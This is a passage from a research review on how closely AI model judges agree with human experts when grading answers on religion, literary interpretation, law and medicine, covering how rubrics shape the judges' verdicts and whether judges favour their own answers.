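The reference answers have limited authority here. GPT-4.1 rewrote questions from existing datasets as short questions with single answers, then graded responses against those answers. Bhatia and colleagues recognise that many Islamic questions have several valid answers and leave the grading of disputed cases to future work.

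### How the standard decides the grade

One question in FiqhQA is about the ruling on holding a funeral prayer for someone whose body is elsewhere. The dispute over this prayer goes back to one the Prophet Muhammad offered for the Najashi, the ruler of Abyssinia, who had died far away. A model might answer that Muslims should offer such a prayer because the Prophet did.

This answer is correct according to the Shafi'i and Hanbali references. Both schools hold that authentic reports establish the practice, and that anyone who thinks it was a privilege of the Prophet alone must provide evidence. It is wrong according to the Hanafi and Maliki references, because those schools regard the practice as his special privilege and do not prescribe the prayer for anyone else. A perfect judge would give the answer 3 points when using either of the first two references and 1 point when using either of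 the others.

As with divided examiners, averaging the grades would mislead, because none of the four schools holds a halfway position. The most informative reply to a Muslim who has not named a school would probably set out both views. But Atif and colleagues note that extra relevant information may reduce a grade to 2 (partly correct), so such a reply could miss full marks against all four references. A more capable judge would not correct this, because the fault would lie in the choice of references.

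The choice of standard matters just as much when people grade the answers. For the *AI Christian Benchmark* from The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical Protestant organisation, seven Christian scholars graded seven AI systems on common questions such as "Who is Jesus?" and "Is the Bible reliable?" A score of 65 or more out of 100 broadly reflects the Nicene Creed, a fourth-century statement of belief that Catholic, Orthodox and most Protestant churches share. A score of 80 or more also reflects the organisation's own founding documents and the historic Protestant confessions.

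A model judge that reproduced these scholars' grades perfectly would be a good judge of Protestant theology but could still be a poor judge of Christian theology in general. For example, an answer to "What is the gospel?" that scores 70 might say that the Son of God became human, was crucified for humanity's sake and rose again, but not that people are made right with God through faith alone. It meets the standard of the Creed but not the Protestant one. Adding the missing doctrine would raise its score on this scale but might lower it on a Catholic one, because the Council of Trent condemned that doctrine in 1547.

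The study used no model judge, so it provides no evidence of how well one would do. The Gospel Coalition also does not report whether more than one scholar graded each answer or how often the scholars agreed. It planned a larger benchmark for 2026, in which AI models would grade answers using human-written rubrics. The existing grades could help test such judges if several scholars also graded the same answers independently.

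### Essays that only models graded

In *Can LLMs Write Faithfully?* (2025), Mushtaq, Naeem and colleagues had three AI systems write essays on 50 topics taken from the titles of Islamic scholars' blog posts. The systems were GPT-4o, the Islamic chatbot Ansari AI and Fanar, an Arabic-focused model from Qatar. A judge built on o3 scored each of the 150 essays from 1 to 5 on six criteria, including Islamic accuracy and the use of sources. This judge could look up Qur'anic verses and search the web. A second judge with the same tools compared the three essays on each topic and named the best and the worst.

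Looking up a verse shows whether an essay quotes it accurately, and this check doesn't require a scholar. Whether the verse supports the essay's argument is a question of interpretation, so the judges' verdicts on that need checking against scholars' verdicts.

Only one person reviewed the output in this study, and they saw no need for changes. Mushtaq and colleagues don't report that person's qualifications or any measure of agreement, and they leave review by panels of three to five scholars to future work.

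The two model judges disagreed about Islamic accuracy, which gives some reason to doubt them. The scoring judge gave GPT-4o a higher average than Ansari AI, 3.93 against 3.68, but the comparing judge picked Ansari AI as the most accurate on 42 of the 50 topics. This disagreement is more likely to come from different standards or from the format of the task than from a few very poor essays that pulled down Ansari AI's average. Both judges ranked Fanar last, so they may be reliable about large differences. Only scholars' grades could show which judge was right about GPT-4o and Ansari AI.

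### What models say about religion by default

When a question does not specify a religious standpoint, many models leave religion out or give several views equal space. Researchers from Brigham Young University, Baylor, Notre Dame and Yeshiva University tested 14 models, including Claude 4.7 and ChatGPT 5.5, on hundreds of everyday ethical questions. According to Baylor University's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* (2026), most of the 1,125 Americans surveyed expected answers to ethical questions to include religious perspectives, but nearly all the models provided none.

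The consortium's AllFaith Benchmark also tests how models respond to people who are thinking of changing their religion. Nearly every model favoured conversion to Catholicism and discouraged conversion to the Jehovah's Witnesses. Grok had the strongest biases, also favouring Protestants and disfavouring Baha'is and Hindus, while models from Anthropic and Meta had the weakest. Baylor University does not explain how the researchers scored the answers. If a model did the scoring, its own biases could have affected the measured size of the others, and scholars or believers from each faith would need to check its scores.

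The Gospel Coalition found a similar reserve in older models. When asked who Jesus is, GPT-4o gave Christian, Muslim, Jewish, historical and non-religious views. The Gospel Coalition regards this "all sides" approach as a weakness, though a teacher of comparative religion might give the same answer top marks. Of the other systems, DeepSeek R1 and Perplexity broadly guided readers towards Christian faith, while Grok 4, Claude 4 Sonnet and Meta's Llama tended to guide them away from it.

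The Gospel Coalition attributes these differences mainly to deliberate choices by the companies, partly because some systems opened most of their answers to a question with the same sentence. It considers this too improbable to happen without human interference. The repetition is weak evidence, because training can make one opening far more likely than any other even if nobody wrote that sentence into the system.

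A model that gives slanted answers may still be a fair judge, because a judge is usually given a standpoint in a reference answer or rubric, while a model answering a question without one has to choose its own. The Gospel Coalition itself says that every system it tested can give a perfect answer when the prompt asks for one consistent with the Nicene Creed. If so, the slant is in the models' default answers and largely disappears once the prompt states a standard.

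FiqhQA also shows that a model can judge better than it answers. GPT-4o judged only 46% of its own English answers and 28% of its Arabic ones fully correct. Yet when given the reference answer, it agreed with the human graders almost as well as they agreed with each other. Its English answers were much better for the Hanafi school (56% fully correct) than for the Maliki school (37%). Atif and colleagues do not break down the judges' agreement by school, so it is unknown whether the reliability of GPT-4o's verdicts varied in the same way.

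A slant is more likely to affect verdicts when the criteria are vague. Suppose a widow asks how to live with her grief, and a judge has to say which of two replies is more helpful. One draws on the Psalms, and the other recommends a support group. A judge that seldom mentions religion in its own answers might prefer the support group reply, or it might reward the Psalms reply for offering something extra, and we cannot tell which from its own answers alone.

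A direct test would keep answer quality constant and change only the religion. Researchers could write matching advice for someone considering Catholicism and someone considering the Jehovah's Witnesses, have scholars from both faiths confirm that the advice was equally accurate, and check whether the judge grades the two differently. The comparisons between model judges and human graders described above all concern Islam, and the only one with identified experts concerns Islamic law. We therefore can't infer from their agreement figures how well a model would judge Jewish, Catholic, Hindu or Buddhist answers, which rest on different texts and different ideas of who may interpret them.

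## How closely do model judges match literary experts?

Very little research directly tests how well model judges grade literary interpretations. In the closest test so far, four older models gave interpretations of poems higher marks than the poets did. Most studies have models judge stories, poems or translations instead. Agreement with people on these tasks ranges from almost none to fairly close, and some of the most impressive figures measure only how well model judges agree with each other.

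### What graders look for in an interpretation

Teachers and critics mainly want an interpretation to rest on evidence from the text, pay attention to form (such as metre, imagery and narrative voice), hold together as an argument, and add something to what other critics have said. Examiners expect much less originality from a first-year student than editors expect from a scholar.

*The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) includes a question about how one of Othello's speeches shows his jealous suspicions of Desdemona. In the speech, Othello calls her an "excellent wretch" and says that "when I love thee not, Chaos is come again". The expert's ideal answer corrects the question, because Othello has no suspicions at this point in the play and "wretch" was a term of tenderness in Elizabethan English. The evidence therefore rules out an answer that treats the word as an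 insult. But a critic could accept both corrections and still argue that the mention of chaos prepares the audience for the jealousy to come. The ideal answer treats the speech as unambiguous love, so a judge that only checks whether other answers match it might mark this critic down.

Some automatic tests don't grade originality. In *Fann or Flop* (2025), a benchmark on Arabic poetry, a model judge compares explanations of poems with reference explanations and grades them only for faithfulness and fluency.

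Grading an interpretation is a different task from grading creative writing. Someone grading an essay about a poem assesses how well the essay supports its claims, which doesn't depend on how good the poem is.

Trained people can agree fairly well on short interpretations. In *What Does AI Do for Cultural Interpretation?* (Zhi, Long and colleagues, 2026), 400 American adults picked out features of three poems and explained their effects. Two graders with English degrees, one of them a doctoral student, scored the answers with a rubric. On a sample of 70 participants, the graders' intraclass correlation was .76 for the quality of the interpretation and the writing. The graders had trained together, and each explanation was only two or three sentences long, so scholars grading full essays would probably agree less. The study did not use a model judge.

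### Close reading as multiple choice

Close reading is the detailed analysis of how a passage's language and form create meaning. Sui, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) built *KRISTEVA*, a set of 1,331 multiple-choice questions, to test it. They started with 49 exam essays from an introductory university course on classical literature and dropped those that had scored below 80%. GPT-4o then extracted the students' points about style and historical or literary context, and these points became the correct answers. For seven of the 11 question types, another model, o1-preview, wrote three wrong answers that resembled the correct one but offered a less convincing interpretation. The course instructor checked that less reasonable alternatives were possible for each correct answer.

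The 19 models tested, all from 2024, scored between 49.7% and 69.7%, where guessing would give about 25%. Three doctoral students in the humanities answered a subset of the questions and scored 61.5%, 65.4% and 74.7%, so the best model, Microsoft's Phi-4, scored higher overall than two of them. Sui and colleagues report that people beat the best model on 10 of the 11 question types, but they used the highest of the three students' scores for each type. The students answered so few questions of some types that one scored 75% and the other two scored zero.

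The best score was 98.6% for locating a stylistic feature in a passage, but only 35.7% for ranking which contexts mattered most, where guessing would score 33.3%. Top scores were at least 67.5% on every question type with model-written wrong answers and at most 62.3% on the other four. Sui and colleagues suspect that the model-written wrong answers were too easy to spot. But the doctoral students also did worse on the other four types, so those may simply be harder.

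Multiple choice removes much of what makes interpretation difficult. A model has to recognise a good point, but it doesn't have to find one, support it with quotations or fit it into an argument. It also can't choose a better reading than the student's, because none is among the options. Even in this format, the doctoral students' agreement with each other (alpha) was only .52 to .64, and it was lower for a pair from different departments. *KRISTEVA* also tests models as readers rather than as judges. A model probably has to read well to grade essays well, but it may still grade too generously.

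### The 94% agreement in SAGE

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *SAGE*, report more than 94% agreement between raters on literary qualities. Both raters were GPT-5-mini, and no human expert graded the stories.

The study covers 100 short stories: 50 by canonical authors such as Chekhov and Woolf, 30 from pulp magazines and 20 by language models. GPT-5-mini scored each from 1 to 5 on 12 qualities in three groups: cultural (such as the treatment of power), emotional (such as access to characters' inner lives) and philosophical (such as moral reflection). The first evaluator worked in five rounds: it gave initial scores, checked for assumptions it had imposed on the story, made sure it had kept the three groups apart, reviewed its evidence and settled on final scores. A second evaluator scored the story in a single pass. Wang and Zhou counted the two as agreeing when their scores were less than half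 a point apart.

This test is easy to pass because the scores are close together. The canonical stories' emotional scores have a standard deviation of .31. If they follow a bell curve, two canonical stories picked at random would be within half a point of each other about 75% of the time. That figure is based on averages over four qualities, and it would be lower for a single quality if, as is likely, those scores vary more. The second evaluator also may not have been independent. According to the main text, it worked without the first evaluator's output, but according to the appendix, it received all five rounds.

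Wang and Zhou also had the model score stories from the title and author alone. The overall average was 3.72, compared with 3.74 from the full text. They suggest that textual analysis and critical reputation may lead to the same assessment. But the model may have recognised famous stories from their text and scored their reputation both times. It is also unclear what reputation the model could have used for the 20 machine-written stories.

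Canonical works scored 4.02 on average, pulp fiction 3.85 and machine-written stories 2.83. This is some evidence that the scores reflect quality, though half the machine-written stories were included because people had rated them average or poor. The 94% shows only that GPT-5-mini is consistent, not that its scores are right. Wang and Zhou acknowledge that they still need to compare the scores with those of professional critics, yet in their conclusion they call the reliability "comparable to expert literary criticism". Even if that comparison succeeded, it wouldn't show that the model can grade essays about stories.

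### Stories, poems and translations

Early model judges did badly on fiction. *Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-judge for Personalized Creative Judgment* (2025) describes a 2023 study in which Chakrabarty and colleagues adapted the Torrance tests of creative thinking into 14 yes-or-no questions about stories. Creative-writing experts applied the questions to 48 stories, and none of the models tested as judges gave assessments that correlated positively with the experts' assessments.

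*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026), a newer study, also found little agreement. It used 100 stories from an online writing forum and 100 by five recent models. Human readers gave the two groups similar marks for creativity, 3.16 and 3.27 out of 5. The judge, a single open model, gave the human-written stories 4.90 on average and every machine-written story a 5. On the human-written stories, its rank correlation with the readers was .23 for creativity, .31 for elaboration and .01 for surprise. Differences in readers' tastes in fiction may explain part of the low correlation, but not the perfect marks.

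Model judges can also be too strict about fiction. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025), a model judge recognised only three of 150 creative plots as creative, and its scores had a correlation of .16 with those of human reviewers.

Results for poetry depend heavily on how much the poems differ in quality. In *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?* (2025), Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, ranked poems from three preset classes (good, medium and bad) with a correlation of .87. This shows that it could tell good poems from bad ones, but it doesn't show whether it would agree with experts about two good poems. *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026) reports a correlation of .74 between a judge and one human rater on 30 poems, compared with .89 on 30 meeting summaries.

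*Capabilities and Evaluation Biases of Large Language Models* (2025) compared human experts' and model judges' scores for 150 machine-written poems in the style of the Tang dynasty, which has strict rules of sound and rhythm. The experts gave one model's poems 4.56 for relevance to the theme but only 1.72 for following these rules, and some of that model's Chinese verses contained English words. The model judges did not penalise these faults. For the poems by the model that the experts rated best, the judges' scores did not correlate significantly with the experts' on any quality.

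The clearest comparison for literary translation concerns Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) compared the majority verdict of three 2026 models on 300 English translations with the author's labels. Agreement (kappa) was .65 on whether a translation contained a major error, but .42 when the labels also separated minor errors from valid translations. The best single model found 73% of the major errors. Only one person labelled the translations, so the study can't show whether another Pali scholar would have agreed with the author more closely than the models did.

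Preferences between good translations are harder to predict. *AI translation of literary texts is "fine", but readers still prefer human translations* (2026) compared professional and machine translations of the openings of 15 recent novels. On close reading, readers significantly preferred the professional versions, while automatic metrics favoured the machine ones. *Better Literary Translation* (2026) avoided the cost of experts by comparing four model judges with each other. The judges agreed on 88.9% of rankings between translation systems, but a literary translator might rank the systems differently.

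### Direct tests on interpretation

The most direct test is in *Poller* (Wang, Wong and colleagues, 2026). Five Chinese poets supplied 40 unpublished poems, so no model could have seen published criticism of them. GPT-4-Turbo interpreted each poem under eight headings, including imagery, rhythm and emotion. The poets scored the interpretations on a scale of 0 to 100 and gave an average of 79. Four model judges using the same scale averaged between 88 and 93, and each scored the interpretations higher than the poets did under every heading.

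Wang and colleagues then prompted the judges to act as the poet and gave them biographical details, the poet's views on poetry and critics' comments. In another version, the judge also had to state its role before scoring. The table gives the average gap between each judge's mean scores and those of the poets.

| Judge | Plain prompt | Playing the poet | Stating the role first |
|---|---|---|---|
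| GPT-4-Turbo | 14.4 | 10.5 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.6 | 9.5 | 6.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.0 | 11.9 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Turbo | 8.6 | 13.6 | 6.6 |

As with the clinical judges that matched physicians' pass rates, a small gap between averages does not mean a judge can tell good interpretations from bad ones. With the plain prompt, Qwen had the smallest gap, but its average was exactly 90 under five headings and exactly 80 under a sixth, so it may have given nearly every interpretation the same mark. The role-playing prompts may therefore have lowered the judges' marks without making them better at telling good interpretations from bad. Correlating the judges' marks with the poets' would help to settle this.

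The poets' marks also measure how well an interpretation matches what the author meant. Hirsch would accept that standard, but Fish locates meaning in communities of readers and gives the poet no special authority. Critics might have given high marks to an interpretation that surprised the poet.

*Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (Kubesch, Huber and Havas, 2026) compared language models with ordinary graders on 101 school-leaving exams, each containing a literary interpretation and either a letter to the editor or a commentary. The main judge was Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024. At best, it matched the human's final grade, on a five-point scale, 32.8% of the time. On the longer task, apparently the interpretation, its best agreement with the human grader (weighted kappa) was .50 to .55 across content, structure, language and style. On the shorter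 task it was .22 to .37. Each exam had only one human grader, and the best figures are slightly inflated because Kubesch and colleagues tried many prompts on the same exams.

The newest judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, ranked 17 models almost exactly as human experts did when Foster and colleagues used it on questions about language, logic and literature. But the experts graded answers to the 236 original questions, while Sol graded answers to reworded versions of 222 of them. Foster and colleagues point out that they therefore did not measure agreement on individual answers. Ranking was also fairly easy, because the models ranged from raw ones that could hardly answer the questions to Claude Fable 5. Only two of the 11 question writers were literary scholars.

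### Do results on writing carry over to interpretation?

Model judges' leniency towards creative writing probably extends to literary interpretation to some degree, since they gave very high marks to both machine-written stories and machine-written interpretations of poems. Their weakness in judging form may extend to interpretation too, so a judge that overlooks broken metre in a poem may also accept an essay's false claim that the metre is regular.

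Other parts of grading an interpretation could be easier. A judge can check an essay's quotations against the text, much as the clinical judges checked summaries against patient records, but it has no similar reference for judging how surprising a story is. A judge that fails on creativity might therefore still be useful for catching misquotations. None of these studies had the same judge grade both stories and essays about them, so they can't show how closely the two skills are related.

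A better experiment would use about 100 essays by students and scholars on a few literary works. At least five literary scholars from different critical schools would grade every essay without knowing its author, giving separate marks for evidence, form, coherence and originality. They would grade some essays again months later, to distinguish slips from lasting differences of view. Several current model judges would grade the same essays, and researchers would compare each model's marks with each scholar's individually, separately for each literary work.

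A cheaper pilot could start from Zhi and colleagues' public data, which include 423 sets of answers from people who had no AI help. Researchers would need more graders and at least one model judge. They could then add the answers from people who had seen an AI interpretation, to check whether the judge rates these higher than the human graders do.

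## How much does the verdict depend on the rubric?

A rubric can greatly improve a judge's agreement with an examiner if the model is capable enough to apply it. But in most studies that show this, the human graders used the same rubric or a closely related standard, so the studies show that a rubric helps a judge reproduce a particular standard, whether or not that standard is good. In a study that measured performance against a different standard, both lawyers and models did better without a rubric.

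### The same exam scripts with different guidance

Al Zubaer had 27 models grade the same German exam scripts with four prompts. The first prompt asked for a grade from 0 to 18 with almost no guidance. The other three added the instructions for human markers, together with a sample solution, a rubric or both. The table gives the weighted kappas between some of the models' grades and the human grades, with criminal law first and public law second.

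| Judge | Neither | Sample solution | Rubric | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | .31 / .58 | .39 / .79 | .56 / .85 | .60 / .91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | .16 / .57 | .43 / .68 | .48 / .86 | .57 / .88 |
| GPT-5.2 | .31 / .36 | .47 / .62 | .30 / .69 | .43 / .87 |
| GPT-5.1 | .18 / .60 | .15 / .47 | .15 / .40 | .09 / .36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | .00 / .01 | .03 / .12 | .07 / .18 | .06 / .17 |

For GPT-5 and Gemini, the rubric helped more than the sample solution, and having both helped most. The solution contains more law, but only the rubric gives the points for each part. The first prompt also lacked the marking instructions, so the gain from the first column to the others is not due to the solution or rubric alone.

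GPT-5.1 did worse with more guidance, and Al Zubaer does not explain why. The model's kappa varied by only about .04 between repeated runs in public law, so random variation probably isn't the cause. A law school that swapped GPT-5 for GPT-5.1 and kept the full prompt would have replaced the best judge in the study with a poor one. The school would need to test each new model on scripts that people had already graded.

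The samples came from earlier studies and were small, with 71 scripts on one criminal case and 16 on one public law case. Adding the solution to the rubric raised GPT-5's kappa in public law from .85 to .91, but with 16 scripts, a rough confidence interval for the .91 runs from .76 to .97, so the gain may be due to chance. Even with a kappa of .91, GPT-5 was at least two points off on a third of the public law scripts. It graded 60% of them too high and 10% too low. In criminal law, it was at least two points off on 58% of the scripts.

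Al Zubaer suggests that criminal law was harder because the scripts were about four times as long and students wrote them at home over several months. Who wrote the rubrics, and when, may also matter. In public law, the instructor who graded the scripts had also written the solution and the rubric, so GPT-5 had the scheme behind the grades. GPT-5 had the same advantage in Cope and colleagues' study, where it used the professors' own rubrics. In criminal law, research assistants graded with a sample solution, and a legal expert wrote the rubric afterwards. The .60 in criminal law may therefore be a better guide to what happens when a rubric only approximates the graders' standard.

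Wendlinger and colleagues had earlier tested the open models Llama 3 and Mixtral on the same criminal law scripts, without giving them a sample solution or rubric. The best correlation was about .06, and they concluded that the task was too complex for language models. The lack of guidance explains only part of this result, since Llama 3.3, a newer model, reached a kappa of only .06 even with a sample solution and rubric, while GPT-5 reached .31 without either.

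### Expert and generated rubrics in medicine

*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4.1's grading with and without a rubric. The real cases came from online medical communities where verified physicians had given advice, which a small model turned into yes-or-no criteria. Two physicians and GPT-4.1 graded answers to 50 cases. GPT-4.1's scores correlated with the physicians' at .54 with the criteria and .26 without them. Without the criteria, it gave mostly high grades, even to some answers with dangerous errors.

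The comparison favours the judge with the rubric because the physicians scored the answers using the same criteria, which the other judge never saw. A fairer test would also have physicians grade the answers without the rubric and compare both versions of the judge with those grades. The figures are also imprecise because there were only 50 cases. The confidence intervals are roughly .31 to .71 with the rubric and −.02 to .50 without it.

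A rubric written for one question seems to help more than general criteria. *RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) used HealthBench conversations to test whether small Qwen models could tell a physician's answer from a bad one. The models did best with the physicians' rubric for that conversation, but 37 criteria shared across many conversations also worked better than no rubric. With coarser criteria, the models often tied the two answers by marking both as satisfactory. This test was probably too easy, because a model had written the bad answers to satisfy rubrics for unrelated questions, so they were simple to spot with a question-specific rubric.

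Because expert rubrics are expensive, Dhole also had a model write them. A small judge model then scored physicians' answers using both the experts' rubrics and the generated ones. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was .43 when the model wrote rubrics unaided, and .55 when it first saw expert rubrics for similar questions. These correlations show how closely scores from generated rubrics match scores from expert ones. They don't show which kind of rubric makes a judge agree more with physicians, because nobody graded the answers directly.

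The unaided rubrics gave the physicians' answers an average score slightly below zero, compared with .37 under the expert rubrics. One of the printed examples, about a woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgical unit, suggests a reason. The generated rubric has five criteria with positive points, such as recommending a transfer if complications arise, and five with negative points that also describe good behaviour, such as not downplaying the urgency. A judge that applied this rubric literally would deduct points for avoiding mistakes, so a perfect answer would gain 17 points, lose 17 and finish with zero.

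### When lawyers did better without a rubric

*JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested rubrics against pairwise comparison on 30 tasks of the kind that large American law firms handle. For each task, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 50 answers at each of three quality levels. The prompt set six qualities, including analytical depth, precision and nuance, to "excellent", "good" or "intermediate".

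Fifty-one attorneys, with a median of ten years' experience, then evaluated the answers. On some tasks, an attorney scored three answers, one from each level, using a rubric that legal experts had written for the task. On other tasks, the attorney compared the three answers in pairs and chose the better one each time. Yang and colleagues pooled the verdicts on each task and checked whether the resulting ranking matched the intended order of the levels. The average rank correlation with that order was .908 for the pairwise choices and only .150 for the rubric scores. The median time was 1.9 minutes for a comparison and 4.7 minutes for a rubric score.

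The .908 overstates how reliable the individual choices were. Attorneys chose the answer from the higher level in 67% of comparisons. With the rubric, the higher-level answer won 54% of the time, counting ties as half. Each pair of levels received about 17 comparisons per task. If each comparison is right 67% of the time, the majority will be right about 93% of the time. Pooling comparisons helps much less when the criteria barely distinguish the levels. When Yang and colleagues compared answers from different levels on a single criterion, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties.

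Model judges also did better with pairwise comparison. GPT-5.4's pooled choices had a rank correlation of .42 with the intended order, while its rubric scores had one of −.25. The correlations are lower than the attorneys', but the advantage of pairwise comparison in individual verdicts was larger. GPT-5.4 favoured the higher-level answer 60% of the time in pairs and 43% with the rubric, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so 89% and 47% of the time. (Claude wrote the answers at all three levels, so a general preference for its own family's work would not explain this.)

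The rubrics' deductions explain part of GPT-5.4's poor result. It gave answers at the lowest, middle and highest levels an average of 9.4, 9.9 and 10.3 points for merits but deducted 1.9, 2.3 and 3.0 for faults, so the totals were almost the same, at 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3. The better answers may have lost more points because they were usually longer and so contained more for the judge to object to.

### Were the "excellent" answers really better?

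This study can be criticized for taking the correct order from the prompts that produced the answers. An attorney with over 30 years' experience thought the variation realistic, but nobody independently established that each "excellent" answer was better legal work. The prompts also raised or lowered all six qualities together, while a real memo may be thorough but unclear. Yang and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 judge answers that were strong in some qualities and weak in others, and pairwise comparison kept a similar advantage (58% against 45%).

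Length is a more serious problem, because the higher-level answer was longer in 99.3% of the attorneys' comparisons. Yang and colleagues then replaced the weaker answer in 300 of these pairs with a new one that was longer than the excellent answer, and 12 attorneys judged their earlier pairs again. Their preference for the excellent answers fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

If being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, length accounts for half of the 26.6-point drop, or 13.3 points, and attorneys would choose the excellent answer 57% of the time if both were equally long. About two-thirds of the original preference above chance would then be associated with length. Some of that may reflect real quality, since a longer memo can cover more risks. The new answers may also have differed in ways other than length.

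Yang and colleagues suggest that attorneys can recognise persuasive force and strategic judgement even when they can't list them in advance. This is plausible, but we would then expect the most experienced attorneys to do best, and they didn't. Attorneys with at least 20 years' experience chose the higher-level answer only 56% of the time, compared with 74% for those with four to seven years. The senior attorneys may have paid less attention to length or valued something other than the six qualities.

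Rubrics can still miss differences in quality. In a sample of 84 criteria from the study, 80% matched one of the six qualities, mostly completeness. A completeness criterion might give a point to a memo for mentioning the risk that a regulator will block a merger. A memo that mentions the risk in one sentence would earn the same point as one that explains how likely it is and how to reduce it.

The results may differ from GradeLegal's because the answers there varied more in quality. The German public law scripts received between 1 and 15 points, and weak scripts probably left out whole issues, which are easy to catch with a rubric. A single strong model wrote all the answers in the American study, so even the weaker ones probably covered most of the expected points. If this is right, rubrics work best when answers differ in what they cover, and pairwise comparison when they differ mainly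 in how well they argue.

### Predicting the verdict from the criterion alone

A judge should reach its verdict by comparing the answer with the criterion. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested whether a classifier could predict the verdict without seeing the answer. They had Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, judge answers by four other small models against HealthBench's criteria. They then trained the classifier on 80% of the criteria, using only each criterion's wording and the judge's verdict.

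On the remaining criteria, the classifier predicted the verdicts with a balanced accuracy of .80 to .88, depending on which model had written the answers, compared with .50 for guessing. Balanced accuracy is the average of the classifier's accuracy on "met" and "not met" verdicts.

This does not show that the wording caused the verdicts, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Nearly all answers will be polite, for example, but few will ask whether a patient takes blood thinners. The classifier could learn this pattern even from a perfect judge's verdicts. Some HealthBench criteria also describe faults, such as failing to tell the user to call for help, and a decent answer will rarely meet those. In line with this, words such as "fails" and "not" were more common in criteria that the judge had marked unmet.

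Bagaria and colleagues therefore also tested the judge directly. For each of 493 criteria, another small model wrote one answer meant to meet the criterion and one meant to violate it. The judge told them apart correctly in only 38% of pairs, reversed them in 18%, and gave both the same verdict in 44%. The researchers inspected the pairs by hand, but some answers may still not have met or violated the criterion as intended.

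Another test reversed the criterion and left the answer unchanged. The judge changed its verdict as expected in 17% of cases for one model's answers and 32% for another's. These figures are harder to interpret, because an answer can fail both a criterion and its opposite. For example, an answer that never mentions antibiotics neither recommends them nor advises against them.

Both tests suggest that this judge often responded poorly to the material it was given, but it was a small model from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current models. Evaluators can check their own judge with little effort by giving it answers to the wrong questions. If it still marks many content criteria as "met", its verdicts do not depend enough on the answer.

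### What goes into a rubric

Even a capable judge will give unfair grades if the rubric is badly designed. Suppose an English law student has to advise someone on whether they can get a refund for a drill they bought from a shop 20 days ago. The box said "suitable for concrete", but the drill burned out the first time the buyer used it on a concrete wall.

English consumer law requires goods to be of satisfactory quality, fit for their purpose and as described. If they fail any of these requirements, the buyer generally has 30 days to return them for a refund. The student argues that the drill did not match its description, mentions the 30-day limit and concludes that the buyer can get a refund. The lecturer's sample solution deals only with satisfactory quality. The table shows the student's points under a rubric based on that solution and under one that also accepts other arguments.

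| Single-path rubric | Points | Rubric with alternatives | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that goods must be of satisfactory quality (2) | 0 | States that goods must be of satisfactory quality, fit for purpose or as described (2) | 2 |
| Explains why the drill was not of satisfactory quality (2) | 0 | Explains why the drill failed the requirement the student chose (2) | 2 |
| States the 30-day limit (1) | 1 | States the 30-day limit (1) | 1 |
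| Concludes that the buyer can have a refund (1) | 1 | Draws the conclusion that follows from the limit stated (1) | 1 |
| Total | 2 of 6 | Total | 6 of 6 |

A more accurate judge would not help this student, because it would more faithfully apply a rubric that accepts only one solution path. In Germany, marking the solution wrong could breach the student's right to give a defensible answer.

Listing the alternatives works only if the lecturer thinks of them all. Adding "or any other defensible ground" covers the rest, but then the judge again has to rely on its own knowledge of the law to decide what is defensible. It would be safer to instruct the judge to flag any unlisted alternative for the lecturer, as in Frankfurt's guide for human markers.

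The last criterion matters for follow-on errors. Suppose another student thinks the limit is 14 days and concludes that the buyer can now demand only a repair or replacement. The student should lose the point for the limit, but under the single-path rubric also loses the point for the conclusion, even though it follows correctly from the earlier mistake. The second rubric avoids this double penalty. But if the judge checks each criterion separately, the prompt has to tell it to look up which limit the student stated.

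Rubric writers also have to choose between yes-or-no and graded criteria. Yes-or-no verdicts are easier to check, but they give no credit for a partly correct explanation. Rubric writers can solve this by allowing partial marks or by splitting the explanation into two criteria, such as quoting the box and connecting the quotation to the legal requirement. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, had judges cite evidence from the text and mark each criterion 0 for absent, 1 for partly present or 2 for clearly present.

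Hong and colleagues' system kept the criteria fixed for every answer and used 200 human-graded examples to adjust the judge's scores to the human scale. On student essays, GPT-4o's agreement with human graders (weighted kappa) was .71 with the full system and .44 when it scored directly from the rubric. Much of this gain may come from the adjustment, which the simpler method did not have, although they report that it does not explain all of it. The test did not include specialist fields such as law or medicine.

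Overlapping criteria can accidentally change how much weight each one carries. Dhole found that generated rubrics often gave points for recommending a transfer to hospital and also deducted points for failing to recommend it. If the reward and the penalty are each 10 points, that recommendation makes a difference of 20 points, and other important advice counts for relatively less.

Some errors should fail an answer whatever else it gets right. Yan and colleagues weight criteria from −10 to 10, using the extremes for life-critical details, and divide an answer's total by the maximum positive points. If a rubric has 25 positive points, an answer that earns them all but also makes a −10 error scores 15 out of 25, or 60%. A dangerous but otherwise thorough answer could therefore pass. The marking scheme for the Polish appeal judgments had the same weakness.

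A separate pass-or-fail rule solves the arithmetic problem. In the drill example, an answer could fail outright for telling the buyer that the shop owes nothing and only the manufacturer is responsible, because a buyer who followed that advice might miss the refund deadline. But the rule also makes a judge's mistakes more serious. A good answer would fail if the judge reported a grave error that wasn't there, so a person should confirm the error before it decides the grade. The judge could also miss a real error, so it needs testing on answers that contain grave errors.

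## Does a model judge favour its own answers?

A model judge often favours its own answers, but not always. In one large medical test, each of eight recent models ranked its own answers higher than the other seven did. Other tests found smaller effects, and some judges rate their own answers more harshly than other models' answers. Nearly all the evidence comes from medicine, code, general chat and stories.

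### Separating bias from quality

Suppose a model judge gives its own answers 8 out of 10 on average and other models' answers 6. It may be biased, or its answers may be better. Comparing its grades with correct ones would show whether it overrates its own answers, but this would be favouritism only if it overrates them more than it overrates other models' answers.

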